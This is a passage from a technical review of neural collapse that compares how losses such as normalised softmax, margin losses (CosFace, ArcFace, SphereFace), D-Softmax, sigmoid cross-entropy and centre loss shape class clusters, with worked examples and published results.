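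### When two measures disagree

Even for the same network, whether a class appears to tighten or spread out can depend on the measure. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) compares the usual ratio with a topological measure of within-class variability in networks with six hidden layers, trained with squared error on four image datasets. The usual ratio in the last hidden layer fell by two to three orders of magnitude, while the topological measure rose, ending at about 5.3 times its initial value on CIFAR-100.

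Both trends are possible because the usual ratio divides the variance within classes by the variance between them. If every class doubles in width while the gaps between classes grow a hundredfold, the ratio falls by a factor of 2,500, even though an absolute measure of width rises. This may not be the whole explanation, but it means a falling ratio does not prove that the embeddings of a class have moved closer together. The difference between relative and absolute width matters for a system that uses a fixed distance threshold, but not for one that only compares relative distances.

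### Language models

A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. The embedding represents the context, which is the text so far, and a class consists of all contexts with the same next token.

*Linguistic Collapse* examines language models with up to 205 million parameters, trained on simple synthetic stories. The vocabulary has 29,233 tokens, but the embeddings have only 64 to 1,024 dimensions, so the classes cannot form a regular simplex. Some tokens are also far more common than others.

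Ambiguous contexts make it impossible for classes to shrink to separate points. More than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The model computes the same embedding for this opening whichever token comes next, so that embedding belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of the other continuations. If each of these classes shrank to a point, they would all share the same point, and the model could not distinguish those tokens in any context.

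Cross-entropy itself favours some spread in language models. When several tokens could follow a context, the loss is lowest if the model gives each its true probability. Two contexts with the same next token can have different likely alternatives, so they need different logits and therefore different embeddings. This spread would remain even if training reached the lowest possible loss.

Within these limits, spread fell as the models became larger, especially wider, and trained for longer, up to six epochs. The average alignment between class means and class vectors did not consistently improve. Part of the fall in spread may be a change of scale, because the class means also got longer with width and training. For each pair of classes, the measure of spread divides their average variance twice by the squared distance between their means. Because of the second division, doubling the length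 of every embedding cuts the score to a quarter without changing the shape of the clusters.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) measures the spread in 14 larger pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It groups contexts from Wikipedia articles by their next token and divides the total variance into three parts. Variation among contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91% of the total in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it was 69%. Differences between tokens in the same category accounted for 4% to 13%, and differences between categories accounted for most of the rest.

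The trace ratio, with common tokens given more weight, was about 2 in GPT-2 XL and about 4 to 10 in the other language models, meaning that the variance within classes was that many times the variance between them. Unlike the image networks, these models had not trained repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples, so the conditions were very different. The figures still show that a network can predict tokens well when its classes are far from compact.

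Training can nevertheless tighten the classes of a language model. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that the within-class ratio fell during training in small next-token models with 4 to 64 embedding dimensions. The class means also tended to move toward a regular simplex, especially in the larger models. This is compatible with the large spread that remains in a pretrained model, because the ratio can fall during training and still be high at the end.

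### Training data and held-out data

Most evidence for neural collapse comes from the training examples. Papyan and colleagues also compared their networks with the nearest-class-mean rule on test images, and the two increasingly agreed. When they agree, the network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's embedding, but the embedding can still be far from that mean.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) applies the original procedure to both training and test data. Collapse occurred on the training data in many settings. The test data showed neither strong collapse, in which embeddings gather at the means of their own classes, nor weak collapse, in which each embedding only has to reach one of a fixed set of points.

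Misclassified images alone would prevent the strong version. Suppose a network puts every test embedding exactly at a corner of a regular simplex, but puts the misclassified ones at the wrong corners, spread evenly over the other classes. The ResNet in the original experiments misclassified 0.29% of MNIST test images. At that error rate, the usual ratio would be about 0.006, or 60 times the training images' 0.0001. On ImageNet, where the ResNet misclassified 36% of test images, the ratio would be 1.4. Real embeddings do not sit exactly at the corners, which adds spread, but many errors fall just across a boundary and add less than this calculation assumes.

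According to *Limitations of Neural Collapse*, larger training sets led to stronger collapse on test data but weaker collapse on training data. This may be because a larger set contains more variation for the network to compress but is also more representative of new examples.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) supports the second part of this explanation with a theorem. The theorem bounds the difference between the within-class variance of the training data and that of the whole population. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so its bound would be about three times as large if everything else stayed the same.

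Training and held-out examples also look alike when training has not produced collapse in either set. In Hill and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the within-class ratios of the two sets differed by less than a factor of ten on all four tasks.

When a network trains repeatedly on very few examples of a class, those examples cluster tightly. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied networks that learn a series of tasks and keep training on only a small sample of the earlier data. Neural collapse appeared quickly on the new data and the stored sample, but the remaining examples of the old classes did not necessarily collapse.

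In an illustration with two CIFAR-10 classes and 1% of the old data stored, many different boundaries separated the stored examples perfectly but did not match the boundary between the full classes. Small samples also gave class mean vectors that were too long and covariances that missed some of the directions in which the full classes varied.

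## How do normalisation, margins and thresholds change the clusters?

Cross-entropy leaves classes loose partly because training can lower the loss by lengthening vectors instead of improving their directions, and partly because the gradient fades early. Several losses address one or both problems while keeping the usual dot-product scores. Normalisation holds the lengths constant, while margins and thresholds keep the gradient from fading so early. On ImageNet, normalisation alone brings most of the improvement, but margins help much more in face recognition.

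### Fixing the lengths

NormFace, which Wang and colleagues proposed for face recognition in 2017, is the best-known version of normalised softmax. Because every vector has length 1, spread that doesn't affect the ordinary softmax loss raises the normalised loss. In the example with four points, ordinary softmax gives (4, 1), (4, 3) and (4, 5) the same loss. Their cosines with the class vector (1, 0) are 0.97, 0.80 and 0.62, so normalised softmax with γ = 4 gives losses of 0.0004, 0.0017 and 0.0067.

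*Learning Towards the Largest Margins* proves that the embeddings and the class vectors both need a fixed length. If either can have any length, and K is at most d + 1, the loss can approach its lowest possible value with the two closest class vectors at any angle up to 90 degrees. For example, suppose two class vectors of length 1 are only 10 degrees apart. An embedding of length 100 that points along the difference between them gives the correct class a lead of 17 and a loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the embedding also has length 1 and γ is 16, the lead is at most 2.8, and the loss can fall much further only if the class vectors move apart.

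Normalisation made the clusters much tighter in the long training runs of Koromilas and colleagues. On the CIFAR-100 training images, the distance between same-class embeddings fell from 1.05 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.06 with NormFace. On the earlier reading of this measure, the typical angle fell from about 62 degrees to 14. The effective rank of the class means rose from 57 to 96, out of a possible 99. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell from 0.69 to 0.14.

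Part of this success comes from the choice of γ. Koromilas and colleagues tried eleven values between 1 and about 14 on each CIFAR dataset and reported the most accurate result. The gradient would have shrunk towards zero much earlier with γ set to 64, a common value in face recognition.

### Adding a margin

A margin lowers the correct class's score during training, so an embedding must move closer to its class vector to reach the same loss. In 2016, Liu and colleagues introduced large-margin softmax, which multiplies the angle between an embedding and its class vector by a constant, lowering the cosine. Their SphereFace loss (2017) also fixed the lengths of the class vectors. After NormFace fixed the lengths of both embeddings and class vectors, CosFace (2018) subtracted a constant from the cosine, and ArcFace (preprint, 2018) added a constant to the angle.

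One formula covers the normalised versions. It replaces the correct class's logit, γ cos θ, with

γ(cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃)

and leaves the wrong logits alone. NormFace has m₁ = 1 and m₂ = m₃ = 0. SphereFace raises m₁, ArcFace raises m₂ and CosFace raises m₃.

The margin moves the approximate stopping point derived earlier, where the correct class has a probability of one half. At that point, with 10,000 classes, γ = 64 and a cosine of 0 with every wrong class, the expression in the outer brackets equals ln(9,999)/64, or 0.144. Solving for θ gives the angles below.

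| Loss | Score that γ multiplies | Stopping angle |
|---|---|---|
| NormFace | cos θ | 82° |
| CosFace, margin 0.35 | cos θ − 0.35 | 60° |
| ArcFace, margin 0.5 radians | cos(θ + 0.5) | 53° |
| SphereFace, multiplier 4 | cos 4θ | 20° |

SphereFace uses cos 4θ only up to 45 degrees, then switches to a function that keeps falling as the angle grows. Without this change, an embedding at right angles to its class vector would score as well as one aligned with it, because cos 4θ equals 1 at both 90 and 0 degrees.

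The pull continues past the stopping point, but more weakly. Without a margin, the error probability drops to one in a million at 69 degrees, compared with 45 degrees with the CosFace margin and 40 degrees with the ArcFace margin. A margin can therefore make classes considerably tighter, but it does not by itself pull each class to a single point.

Margins help less when γ is large and there are few classes. In the earlier example with ten classes and an embedding at cosine 0.7, a CosFace margin of 0.35 raises the pull at γ = 64 from 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to about 10⁻⁷, which is still too weak to matter.

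CosFace's margin also depends on normalisation. Without it, a network could make every gap between class scores ten times larger by making its embeddings ten times longer, and the fixed amount that CosFace subtracts would soon become negligible.

### The same optimum, reached differently

*Learning Towards the Largest Margins* argues that NormFace, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace share the same optimum, and so margins do not favour a different arrangement of classes.

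The class margin is the smallest angle between any two class vectors, so it measures separation. The sample margin of an example is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. Among vectors of length 1, the arrangement that maximises the smallest sample margin also maximises the class margin. This holds for any number of classes or dimensions and for classes of unequal size.

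The theorem also determines the embeddings, each of which points in the direction from the average of the nearest other class vectors to its own class vector. If two class vectors are 60 degrees apart, the best embedding for the first is 60 degrees from its own class vector and 120 degrees from the other. Embeddings coincide with their class vectors only when the class vectors are well placed. When K is at most d + 1, the largest possible value of the smallest sample margin is K/(K − 1), and only perfectly compact classes at the corners of a regular simplex reach it.

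For classes of equal size, minimising a general loss that includes these margins leads to the same simplex under mild conditions. One condition limits the ArcFace margin to 60 degrees, well above the usual 0.5 radians (29 degrees). Since ordinary normalised softmax has the same optimum, the practical benefit of a margin must come mainly from how training approaches it.

Setting the class vectors far apart does not guarantee large sample margins. *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that fixed these vectors in advance at very wide angles to each other. The sample margins were smaller than with learned class vectors, and accuracy barely improved.

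Margins can be adjusted for class size. The LDAM loss subtracts an amount proportional to n^(−1/4) from the correct score, where n is the number of examples in the class, so a class with a sixteenth as many examples gets twice the margin. *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* instead proposes a penalty for moving the average of the class vectors away from zero. In theory, if this average is zero, the loss still favours the largest margins when class sizes differ.

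### Separating the pull from the push

A margin leaves the pull within a class and the push between classes in the same softmax, so each still weakens when the other succeeds. D-Softmax, the loss that He and colleagues proposed to remove this entanglement, gives each its own term:

ln(1 + e^(γ(D − z))) + ln(1 + Σ_{j≠c} e^(γz_j))

Here z is the embedding's cosine with its own class vector, z_j is its cosine with the vector of wrong class j, and D is a stopping cosine the user chooses. The first term pulls at half strength when z = D, regardless of where the other classes are. The second term contains only the wrong classes, so it doesn't weaken when the embedding reaches its own class vector.

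He and colleagues tested the loss by training a ResNet-50 on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, with γ = 32. If the wrong classes are at right angles to the embedding, the stopping cosine at this setting is about 0.35 for NormFace and 0.76 for ArcFace.

The table shows results from three of their tests. CFP-FP compares frontal photographs with profiles, and the score is the percentage of pairs the system judges correctly. The IJB-C score is the percentage of same-person pairs the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one different-person pair in 10,000. The MegaFace score is how often the closest match is the right person when the gallery also contains a million other faces.

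| Loss | CFP-FP | IJB-C | MegaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormFace | 87.23 | 85.43 | 91.25 |
| SphereFace | 91.37 | 86.41 | 96.04 |
| ArcFace | 92.26 | 87.29 | 96.97 |
| D-Softmax, D = 0.5 | 88.34 | 85.47 | 92.06 |
| D-Softmax, D = 0.7 | 91.44 | 86.56 | 95.90 |
| D-Softmax, D = 0.9 | 92.27 | 88.17 | 96.94 |
| D-Softmax, D = 1.0 | 92.01 | 86.88 | 96.25 |
| D-Softmax pull (D = 0.9), NormFace push | 90.21 | 85.86 | 93.08 |
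| D-Softmax pull (D = 0.9), ArcFace push | 93.07 | 88.28 | 97.02 |

The baseline already uses normalised vectors, so the gain of nearly six points on MegaFace is beyond what normalisation alone achieves. D-Softmax and ArcFace score almost the same there. The best MegaFace score, 97.02, appears to be the hybrid's, in the last row. The paper's table labels that row as D-Softmax, but the text describes a combination with ArcFace's push, and D-Softmax has its own row at 96.94. He and colleagues give one result per setting, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

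A hybrid that strengthens only the pull and keeps NormFace's push raises the MegaFace score from 91.25 to 93.08. Replacing the push as well raises it to 96.94, so about two-thirds of the gain depends on that change.

The entanglement explains why pulling embeddings towards their own class achieves little by itself. In NormFace, once an embedding has cosine 0.9 with its own class vector, the push from a wrong class fades if the embedding's cosine with that class's vector is below about 0.9, so two classes can remain 26 degrees apart. In D-Softmax, the push fades only below a cosine of about 0.35, or beyond 69 degrees, when the other wrong classes' vectors are at right angles to the embedding.

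A tighter stopping point is not always better. The scores fell when D rose from 0.9 to 1.0, and SphereFace did worse than ArcFace even though its nominal stopping angle is much smaller.

Separating the terms also reduces the computation needed for training, since only the push involves all the classes. Computing the push for one example in sixteen hardly changed the MegaFace score, which was 96.91. With 757,000 people in the training set, He and colleagues instead used a random 1/64 of the wrong classes at each step. This cut the time spent on the loss from 3.12 to 0.21 seconds per step, and the MegaFace score was 94.54, compared with 93.03 for the full NormFace loss. Sampling classes the same way with NormFace lowered its score to 88.92, because removing wrong classes from a shared softmax also weakens the pull.

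### One threshold per class

Sigmoid cross-entropy, also called binary cross-entropy, treats the K classes as K separate yes-or-no questions. For an example of class c, the normalised version is

ln(1 + e^(t_c − γz)) + Σ_{j≠c} ln(1 + e^(γz_j − t_j))

where t_k is a learned threshold for class k, equal to the bias with its sign reversed. The correct score should exceed its threshold and every wrong score should fall below its own. The first term is the same as the pull in D-Softmax, except that training sets the threshold.

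All the examples of a class share its threshold, so their scores for that class have to exceed the same value. Suppose two classes both have a threshold of 5. One example has a correct logit of 12 and a wrong logit of 2, and another has a correct logit of 2 and a wrong logit of −8. Softmax cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 10 in both cases, so both examples have a loss of 0.00005. Sigmoid cross-entropy gives the first a loss of 0.05 and the second a loss of 3.05, so training strongly pulls the second example toward its class vector.

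*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) describes the permitted region for each class as a closed ball around its class vector. With normalised vectors, the region is a bounded cap on the sphere. But without normalisation, the condition w_k · h > t_k permits everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the region extends to infinity. Sigmoid cross-entropy does change when all the logits rise equally. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that removes one of at least 1,049 directions in which features can move without changing the softmax loss. Changes that leave every logit the same still have no effect on the sigmoid loss, as with the vertical stretch in the four-point example.

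The sigmoid loss has the same ideal arrangement as softmax. Li, Xiao and Shen prove this for free embeddings with penalties on length, and Li and colleagues prove it for normalised vectors. Both results assume classes of equal size and K at most d + 1. The two losses differ in their thresholds, because softmax cancels any bias that all the classes share, while the sigmoid loss has a single best value for it.

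For large γ, this best threshold is close to

½ ln(K − 1) + γ(K − 2)/(2(K − 1))

which is slightly above the midpoint between the ideal correct and wrong logits. For ten classes at γ = 16, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.51, whereas the stopping cosine of softmax in a regular simplex is 0.03. With 10,000 classes at γ = 64 and right angles between them, the same balance puts the threshold at 55 degrees, between CosFace and ArcFace, without any margin for the user to set.

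The higher threshold makes the gradient shrink more slowly. Near the simplex, the error probability in softmax is about (K − 1)e^(−γK/(K − 1)). In the sigmoid loss, the error probability on the correct class is about the square root of that, so the gradient still shrinks exponentially as γ grows, but at half the rate.

The training times that Li and colleagues measured on MNIST fit this pattern. At γ = 9, a network needed 1,448 epochs to come close to neural collapse with softmax and 53 with the sigmoid loss. At γ = 16, the sigmoid loss needed 2,076 epochs, about as many as softmax needed at γ = 9.5. The fitted curves grow as e^(0.87γ) for softmax and e^(0.52γ) for the sigmoid loss, while the simple formula predicts exponents of 1.11γ and 0.56γ.

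The sigmoid loss also does better at large γ in their 200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs. Each cell gives the softmax result, then the sigmoid result. Compactness and separation are the rescaled cosine scores for training images.

| γ | Compactness | Separation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.555 / 0.553 | 78.95% / 76.76% |
| 16 | 0.862 / 0.973 | 0.394 / 0.410 | 78.91% / 82.14% |
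| 64 | 0.766 / 0.842 | 0.221 / 0.313 | 77.46% / 82.54% |

At γ = 2, softmax is more accurate than the sigmoid loss, and both produce almost ideal clusters. The sigmoid loss is most accurate at γ = 64, where its classes are much looser, so its higher accuracy does not come simply from tighter clusters.

Without normalisation, the advantage of binary cross-entropy (BCE) over softmax cross-entropy is smaller and less consistent. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and basic augmentation, switching to BCE raised compactness on test images from 85.4% to 90.6% and separation from 25.5% to 30.5%. On CIFAR-100, it raised compactness by only one point and slightly reduced separation. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and augmentation that mixes images, classes were more compact with softmax (95.3%) than with BCE (91.7%).

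The largest difference is in uniform accuracy, which measures how well one threshold shared across the dataset separates scores for correct classes from scores for wrong ones. After Li, Xiao and Shen fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs, uniform accuracy was 34.5% with softmax and 66.9% with the sigmoid loss. Ordinary accuracy was 76.7% and 77.1% respectively. The sigmoid loss trains the network to separate scores with a shared threshold, whereas softmax lets all of an example's logits shift together, which can lower uniform accuracy without changing predictions. Uniform accuracy also uses scores against class vectors, so it doesn't directly show how well a threshold on the distance between two embeddings would work.

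Li and colleagues also tested normalised versions of both losses, with γ = 32, on data with common and rare classes. When the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest, replacing softmax with separate sigmoids raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 83.4% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.5% to 52.2% on CIFAR-100. At a ratio of 10, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.2 points. Li and colleagues suggest that separate sigmoids help because the classes no longer compete within one softmax.

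In open-set tests, some test images belong to classes that were absent from the training data. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen image from a known class gets a higher confidence than one from an unknown class. The sigmoid loss raised AUROC from 84.2% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 87.8% to 90.2% when the unknown images came from 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The gains were 0.6 points on MNIST and 0.8 points on photographs of house numbers. The sigmoid loss did better in all these long-tailed and open-set comparisons, but the smallest gains are hard to judge because the published tables don't report variation between runs.

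### Comparing a class vector with the whole batch

Koromilas and colleagues see a different weakness in NormFace, which is that each embedding competes against only K class vectors. Their first loss, NTCE (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy), reverses the comparison. It starts from the class vector of example i and compares that example with all the embeddings in the batch, the group of examples used for one training step:

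−ln(e^(γ w_c · h_i) / Σ_j e^(γ w_c · h_j))

Here c is the class of example i, the index j runs over the whole batch, and all the vectors have length 1. With CIFAR-100 and a batch of 512, the sum has 512 terms, compared with 100 in NormFace.

About five of those terms belong to members of the same class, and the loss pushes them away from their own class vector. Suppose a class has two examples in the batch, with cosines 0.9 and 0.7, and the other classes contribute almost nothing to the sum. At γ = 10, the closer example contributes 88% of the sum and the farther one 12%. The gradients add up to a net pull of γ(1 − 2 × 0.12), or 7.6, on the farther example and an equal push on the closer one. NTCE therefore evens out the cosines within a class. Once they are equal, the remaining pull depends on the other classes' share of the sum, so it fades as the classes separate, much as in NormFace.

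Their second loss, NONL (negatives-only normalisation loss), leaves all examples of class c out of the sum, including example i itself. It can be written as

−γ w_c · h_i + ln Σ_{j not in c} e^(γ w_c · h_j)

The first part of the loss is linear, so it pulls the embedding toward the class vector with constant strength γ, however close the two already are. Classifying an example correctly therefore no longer stops the gradient.

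In the earlier example with ten classes at γ = 10, tilting every embedding 30 degrees away from its class vector raises the normalised softmax loss by only 0.0005, but raises NONL by 1.49. Koromilas and colleagues prove that, for free embeddings, equal classes and d ≥ K, both losses and NTCE have their minimum when the classes are perfectly compact and form a regular simplex.

In trained networks, this theoretical advantage hardly shows in the distance between same-class embeddings. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.14 with NormFace, 0.10 with NTCE and 0.16 with NONL. On CIFAR-100, all three were between 0.05 and 0.06. The small scale factors may explain this, since NormFace's pull lasts much longer with them than at γ = 64. NONL did arrange the classes sooner. On CIFAR-100, the effective rank of its class vectors reached 95% of the ideal after 35% of training, compared with 53% for NormFace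 and 56% for NTCE.

### How much does plain normalisation achieve?

The experiments of Koromilas and colleagues let us separate the effect of normalisation from that of the new losses. In the training sets for the long-tailed columns below, the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The corruption score is the average error on ImageNet photographs altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, relative to the error of a reference network. Lower scores are better.

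| Loss | CIFAR-100, five runs | ImageNet-1K | Corruption error | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.16 ± 0.20 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 37.4 |
| NormFace | 72.32 ± 0.17 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 35.9 |
| NTCE | 72.78 ± 0.21 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| NONL | 73.38 ± 0.28 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 40.0 |

On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, NormFace accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3 points that separate cross-entropy from the best loss. It also accounts for 2.3 of the 2.5 points gained on corrupted images. Part of the gain on corrupted images may reflect better recognition in general, since NormFace also makes fewer errors on clean images.

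The ImageNet results come from single runs of about 200 GPU-hours each, and the accuracy for each loss is the best of three batch sizes. A difference of 0.1 or 0.3 points between the normalised losses could therefore be due to chance.

Only the two balanced CIFAR datasets have repeated runs. On CIFAR-100, NONL beats cross-entropy by 1.2 points, several times the variation between runs, while NormFace's advantage of 0.16 points is within that variation, so the new loss matters more than normalisation there. On CIFAR-10, the averages range only from 94.5% to 94.8%. The comparison also somewhat favours the normalised losses, because Koromilas and colleagues chose the best of eleven scale factors for each using validation accuracy, and ordinary cross-entropy has no such setting.

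On long-tailed data, normalisation provides more than half of the gain on CIFAR-10 but lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 at all three levels of imbalance tested. The studies of sigmoid cross-entropy also suggest that it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100. At an imbalance ratio of 100, softmax reached 51.5% without normalisation in the 2025 study and 49.5% with it in the 2026 study, although the training procedures may have differed. Koromilas and colleagues found that NTCE and NONL more than made up for the drop in accuracy, but they reported no repeats of their long-tailed experiments.

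Batch size affects the ImageNet ranking as well:

| Loss | Batch of 2,048 | Batch of 4,096 | Batch of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| NormFace | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| NTCE | 76.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| NONL | 75.0 | 76.2 | 76.5 |

With the smallest batch, NONL does worse than ordinary cross-entropy, and NormFace beats cross-entropy by only 0.2 points. Koromilas and colleagues attribute the need for large batches to the number of wrong examples they provide for comparison. A batch of 2,048 has only about two images per class, and so about twice as many embeddings to compare as class vectors.

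That explanation cannot apply to NormFace, which compares each embedding with the same 1,000 class vectors at every batch size but still improves by 0.8 points between 2,048 and 4,096. The training code also raises the learning rate as the batch grows, so the higher rate may account for some of the gain with all three normalised losses. Testing several learning rates at a fixed batch size would separate the two effects. On the CIFAR datasets, which have far fewer classes, accuracy changed little across a wide range of batch sizes when the scale factor was suitable.

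## What changes when the loss measures distance to class centres?

Normalisation, margins and thresholds all keep the dot product as the class score. A loss built on distances can pull each embedding toward one point, its class centre, but this depends on how the distance enters the loss. Squared distances inside a softmax mostly cancel, leaving an ordinary linear classifier. Centre loss, a strong penalty on length, and harmonic loss all pull embeddings toward a point, but they differ in how long the pull lasts, and some barely constrain the spacing between centres.

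### What a distance guarantees

A metric is a distance that obeys a few rules, two of which matter here. The distance between two points is zero only if they coincide. The triangle inequality also holds, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going from x to z through a third point y is never shorter than going directly.

Unlike distances, dot products don't guarantee that a vector matches itself best, or that two embeddings that match the same class vector well are similar to each other. In the four-point example, the class vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 4 with the embedding (4, 5). The embedding (4, −5) also has a dot product of 4 with this class vector, but its dot product with (4, 5) is −9.

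With a metric, closeness to a shared centre carries over to pairs. Suppose every embedding lies within r of its class centre, and any two centres are more than 4r apart. Two members of the same class are at most 2r apart, because the detour through their centre is at most r + r. For members h and h′ of different classes a and b, the triangle inequality gives

d(c_a, c_b) ≤ d(c_a, h) + d(h, h′) + d(h′, c_b) ≤ 2r + d(h, h′)

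The left side is more than 4r, so h and h′ are more than 2r apart. Every same-class pair is then closer than every different-class pair, and a single threshold of 2r separates the two kinds of pair. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Large Margin Discriminative Loss for Classification*, call embeddings with this property ideal. If the system only assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, the centres need only be more than 2r apart for every assignment to be correct.

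The class means in the four-point example are 8 apart. When the second coordinates are ±1, r is 1 and the guarantee holds. At ±3 the guarantee no longer applies, because 4r is 12, but same-class pairs (6 apart) are still closer than different-class pairs (at least 8 apart). The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. At ±5 same-class pairs are 10 apart, farther apart than the closest different-class pairs. The guarantee covers new inputs only if they fall within r of the right centre, which no training loss can ensure.

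The angle between two directions is also a metric, so the guarantee applies to angles. If all the class centres are at right angles to each other, the guarantee requires every embedding to lie within 22.5 degrees of its centre. This is much tighter than the 40 degrees at which ArcFace's pull had almost vanished in the earlier example with 10,000 classes.

Some popular distances, such as cosine distance and squared Euclidean distance, are not metrics because they break the triangle inequality. For example, cosine distance is 0.29 between directions 45 degrees apart and 1 between directions 90 degrees apart, so two 45-degree steps add up to less than one 90-degree step. The guarantee still holds for squared distances if the factor rises from 4 to 16.

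### Squared distances cancel inside softmax

An obvious way to build a loss from distances is to keep softmax and use −‖h − w_k‖² as the logit of class k, so that w_k becomes the centre of the class. Expanding the square gives

−‖h − w_k‖² = −‖h‖² + 2w_k · h − ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are the logits of a linear layer with class vectors 2w_k and biases fixed at −‖w_k‖².

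Suppose the first class has its centre at (1, 0) and the second at (−1, 0). The embedding (4, 1) has squared distances of 10 and 26 to these centres, and (4, 5) has squared distances of 34 and 50. The difference is 16 in both cases, so the vertical spread still doesn't affect the loss. For an embedding of the first class that lies on its own centre, the difference is only 4 and the loss is 0.018. Moving it past the centre to (4, 0) raises the difference to 16 and lowers the loss to about 10⁻⁷. Gradient descent therefore moves the embedding away from its centre, even though the loss formula includes the distance to that centre.

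*Center Contrastive Loss for Metric Learning* (Cai, Xiong and Tian, 2023) shows that the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. A softmax over these squared distances is therefore normalised softmax with a different scale factor, so fixing the lengths does not produce a new loss either.

With plain distances instead of squared ones, the loss can be lowest exactly at the class centre w_c. By the triangle inequality, the lead d(h, w_j) − d(h, w_c) is at most the distance between w_j and w_c, and it reaches that maximum when h lies on w_c. If the centres do not all lie on one line, w_c is the only position that gives the largest lead over every rival, so the loss is lowest there.

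The pull towards an embedding's own class centre still fades early. An embedding 10 units from its own centre and 50 units from each of nine others has an error probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so almost no gradient remains to move it closer. Multiplying all distances by a constant greater than 1 has the same effect as raising γ in normalised softmax.

### Centre loss

Wen and colleagues introduced centre loss for face recognition in 2016. It adds a separate term to cross-entropy:

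cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖h − c_y‖²

Here c_y is a stored centre for the example's class y, separate from the class vector w_y. *Boosting Standard Classification Architectures Through a Ranking Regularizer* (Taha, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how, after each batch, every centre shifts toward the average of its class's embeddings in that batch. A rate α limits the shift so that a few odd examples cannot move the centre far. The proposed settings are λ = 0.003 and α = 0.5.

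The extra pull is λ times the distance to the centre. It does not depend on whether the network already classifies the example correctly, so it reduces the vertical spread that cross-entropy leaves unchanged. If gradient descent moves the four embeddings freely with a learning rate of 0.1, this pull halves the vertical gap about every 2,300 steps.

Centre loss alone would be useless for classification, because it is zero when all the embeddings coincide, so cross-entropy has to keep the classes apart. Even the combined loss can fall without the clusters becoming narrower relative to the gaps between them. For example, making every embedding ten times shorter and every class vector ten times longer leaves the logits unchanged but divides the centre term by 100. Only a limit on the class vectors, such as weight decay, discourages this rescaling.

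One centre per class suits some datasets better than others. Taha and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on five sets of photographs with many similar categories, such as aircraft models and bird species. On Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, centre loss was about four points less accurate than plain softmax with two of the three networks. Taha and colleagues argue that photographs of one person form a single cluster, whereas photographs of one breed vary too much to share a centre. But they kept the λ and α values proposed for faces, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

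Magnet loss gives each class several centres to allow for variety within the class. It regroups all the training examples after every epoch, and Taha and colleagues left it out of their experiments because this takes so much computation.

Triplet-centre loss explicitly pushes examples away from wrong centres. It penalises an example unless its squared distance to the nearest wrong centre exceeds the squared distance to its own centre by a margin. The ‖h‖² terms cancel in this difference too. If an example's own centre is (4, 0) and the wrong centre is (−4, 0), the difference is 64 for both (4, 1) and (4, 5), so this loss by itself does not reduce the vertical spread.

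Nguyen and colleagues worry that centre loss can map a whole class to one point, which would make the network insensitive to differences between inputs. Their loss pulls an embedding towards its class centre only when it lies farther away than a chosen radius. A second term pushes each class away from the decision boundaries. If training brings every embedding within δ of its centre and more than δ from the flat boundary with each other class, same-class pairs are at most 2δ apart and different-class pairs are more than 2δ apart.

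Cai and colleagues remove the mismatch between centres and class vectors by using one set of vectors for both. They scale all vectors to length 1 and add the centre term to normalised softmax with a CosFace margin. On unit vectors the centre term is −2λ times the cosine, so it adds a pull of constant strength. That pull is 4 at λ = 2, the value they use in an illustration on MNIST. Normalised softmax alone gave a pull of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the earlier example with γ = 64 and a cosine of 0.7.

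### A strong penalty on length

In *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025) obtain much tighter classes without storing any centres. They insert a small linear layer before the last layer and add λ‖h‖² to cross-entropy, where h is the new layer's output. This penalty pulls all embeddings toward the origin, while cross-entropy pushes each class out in its own direction.

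For fixed class vectors, the combined loss has a single minimum per class, because cross-entropy is convex in the embedding and the penalty is strictly convex. In the four-point example with λ = 0.01, both members of class A settle at about (1.96, 0), whether their second coordinates start at ±1 or ±5. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's longer argument assumes that the network already classifies every example correctly and that training has not yet converged.

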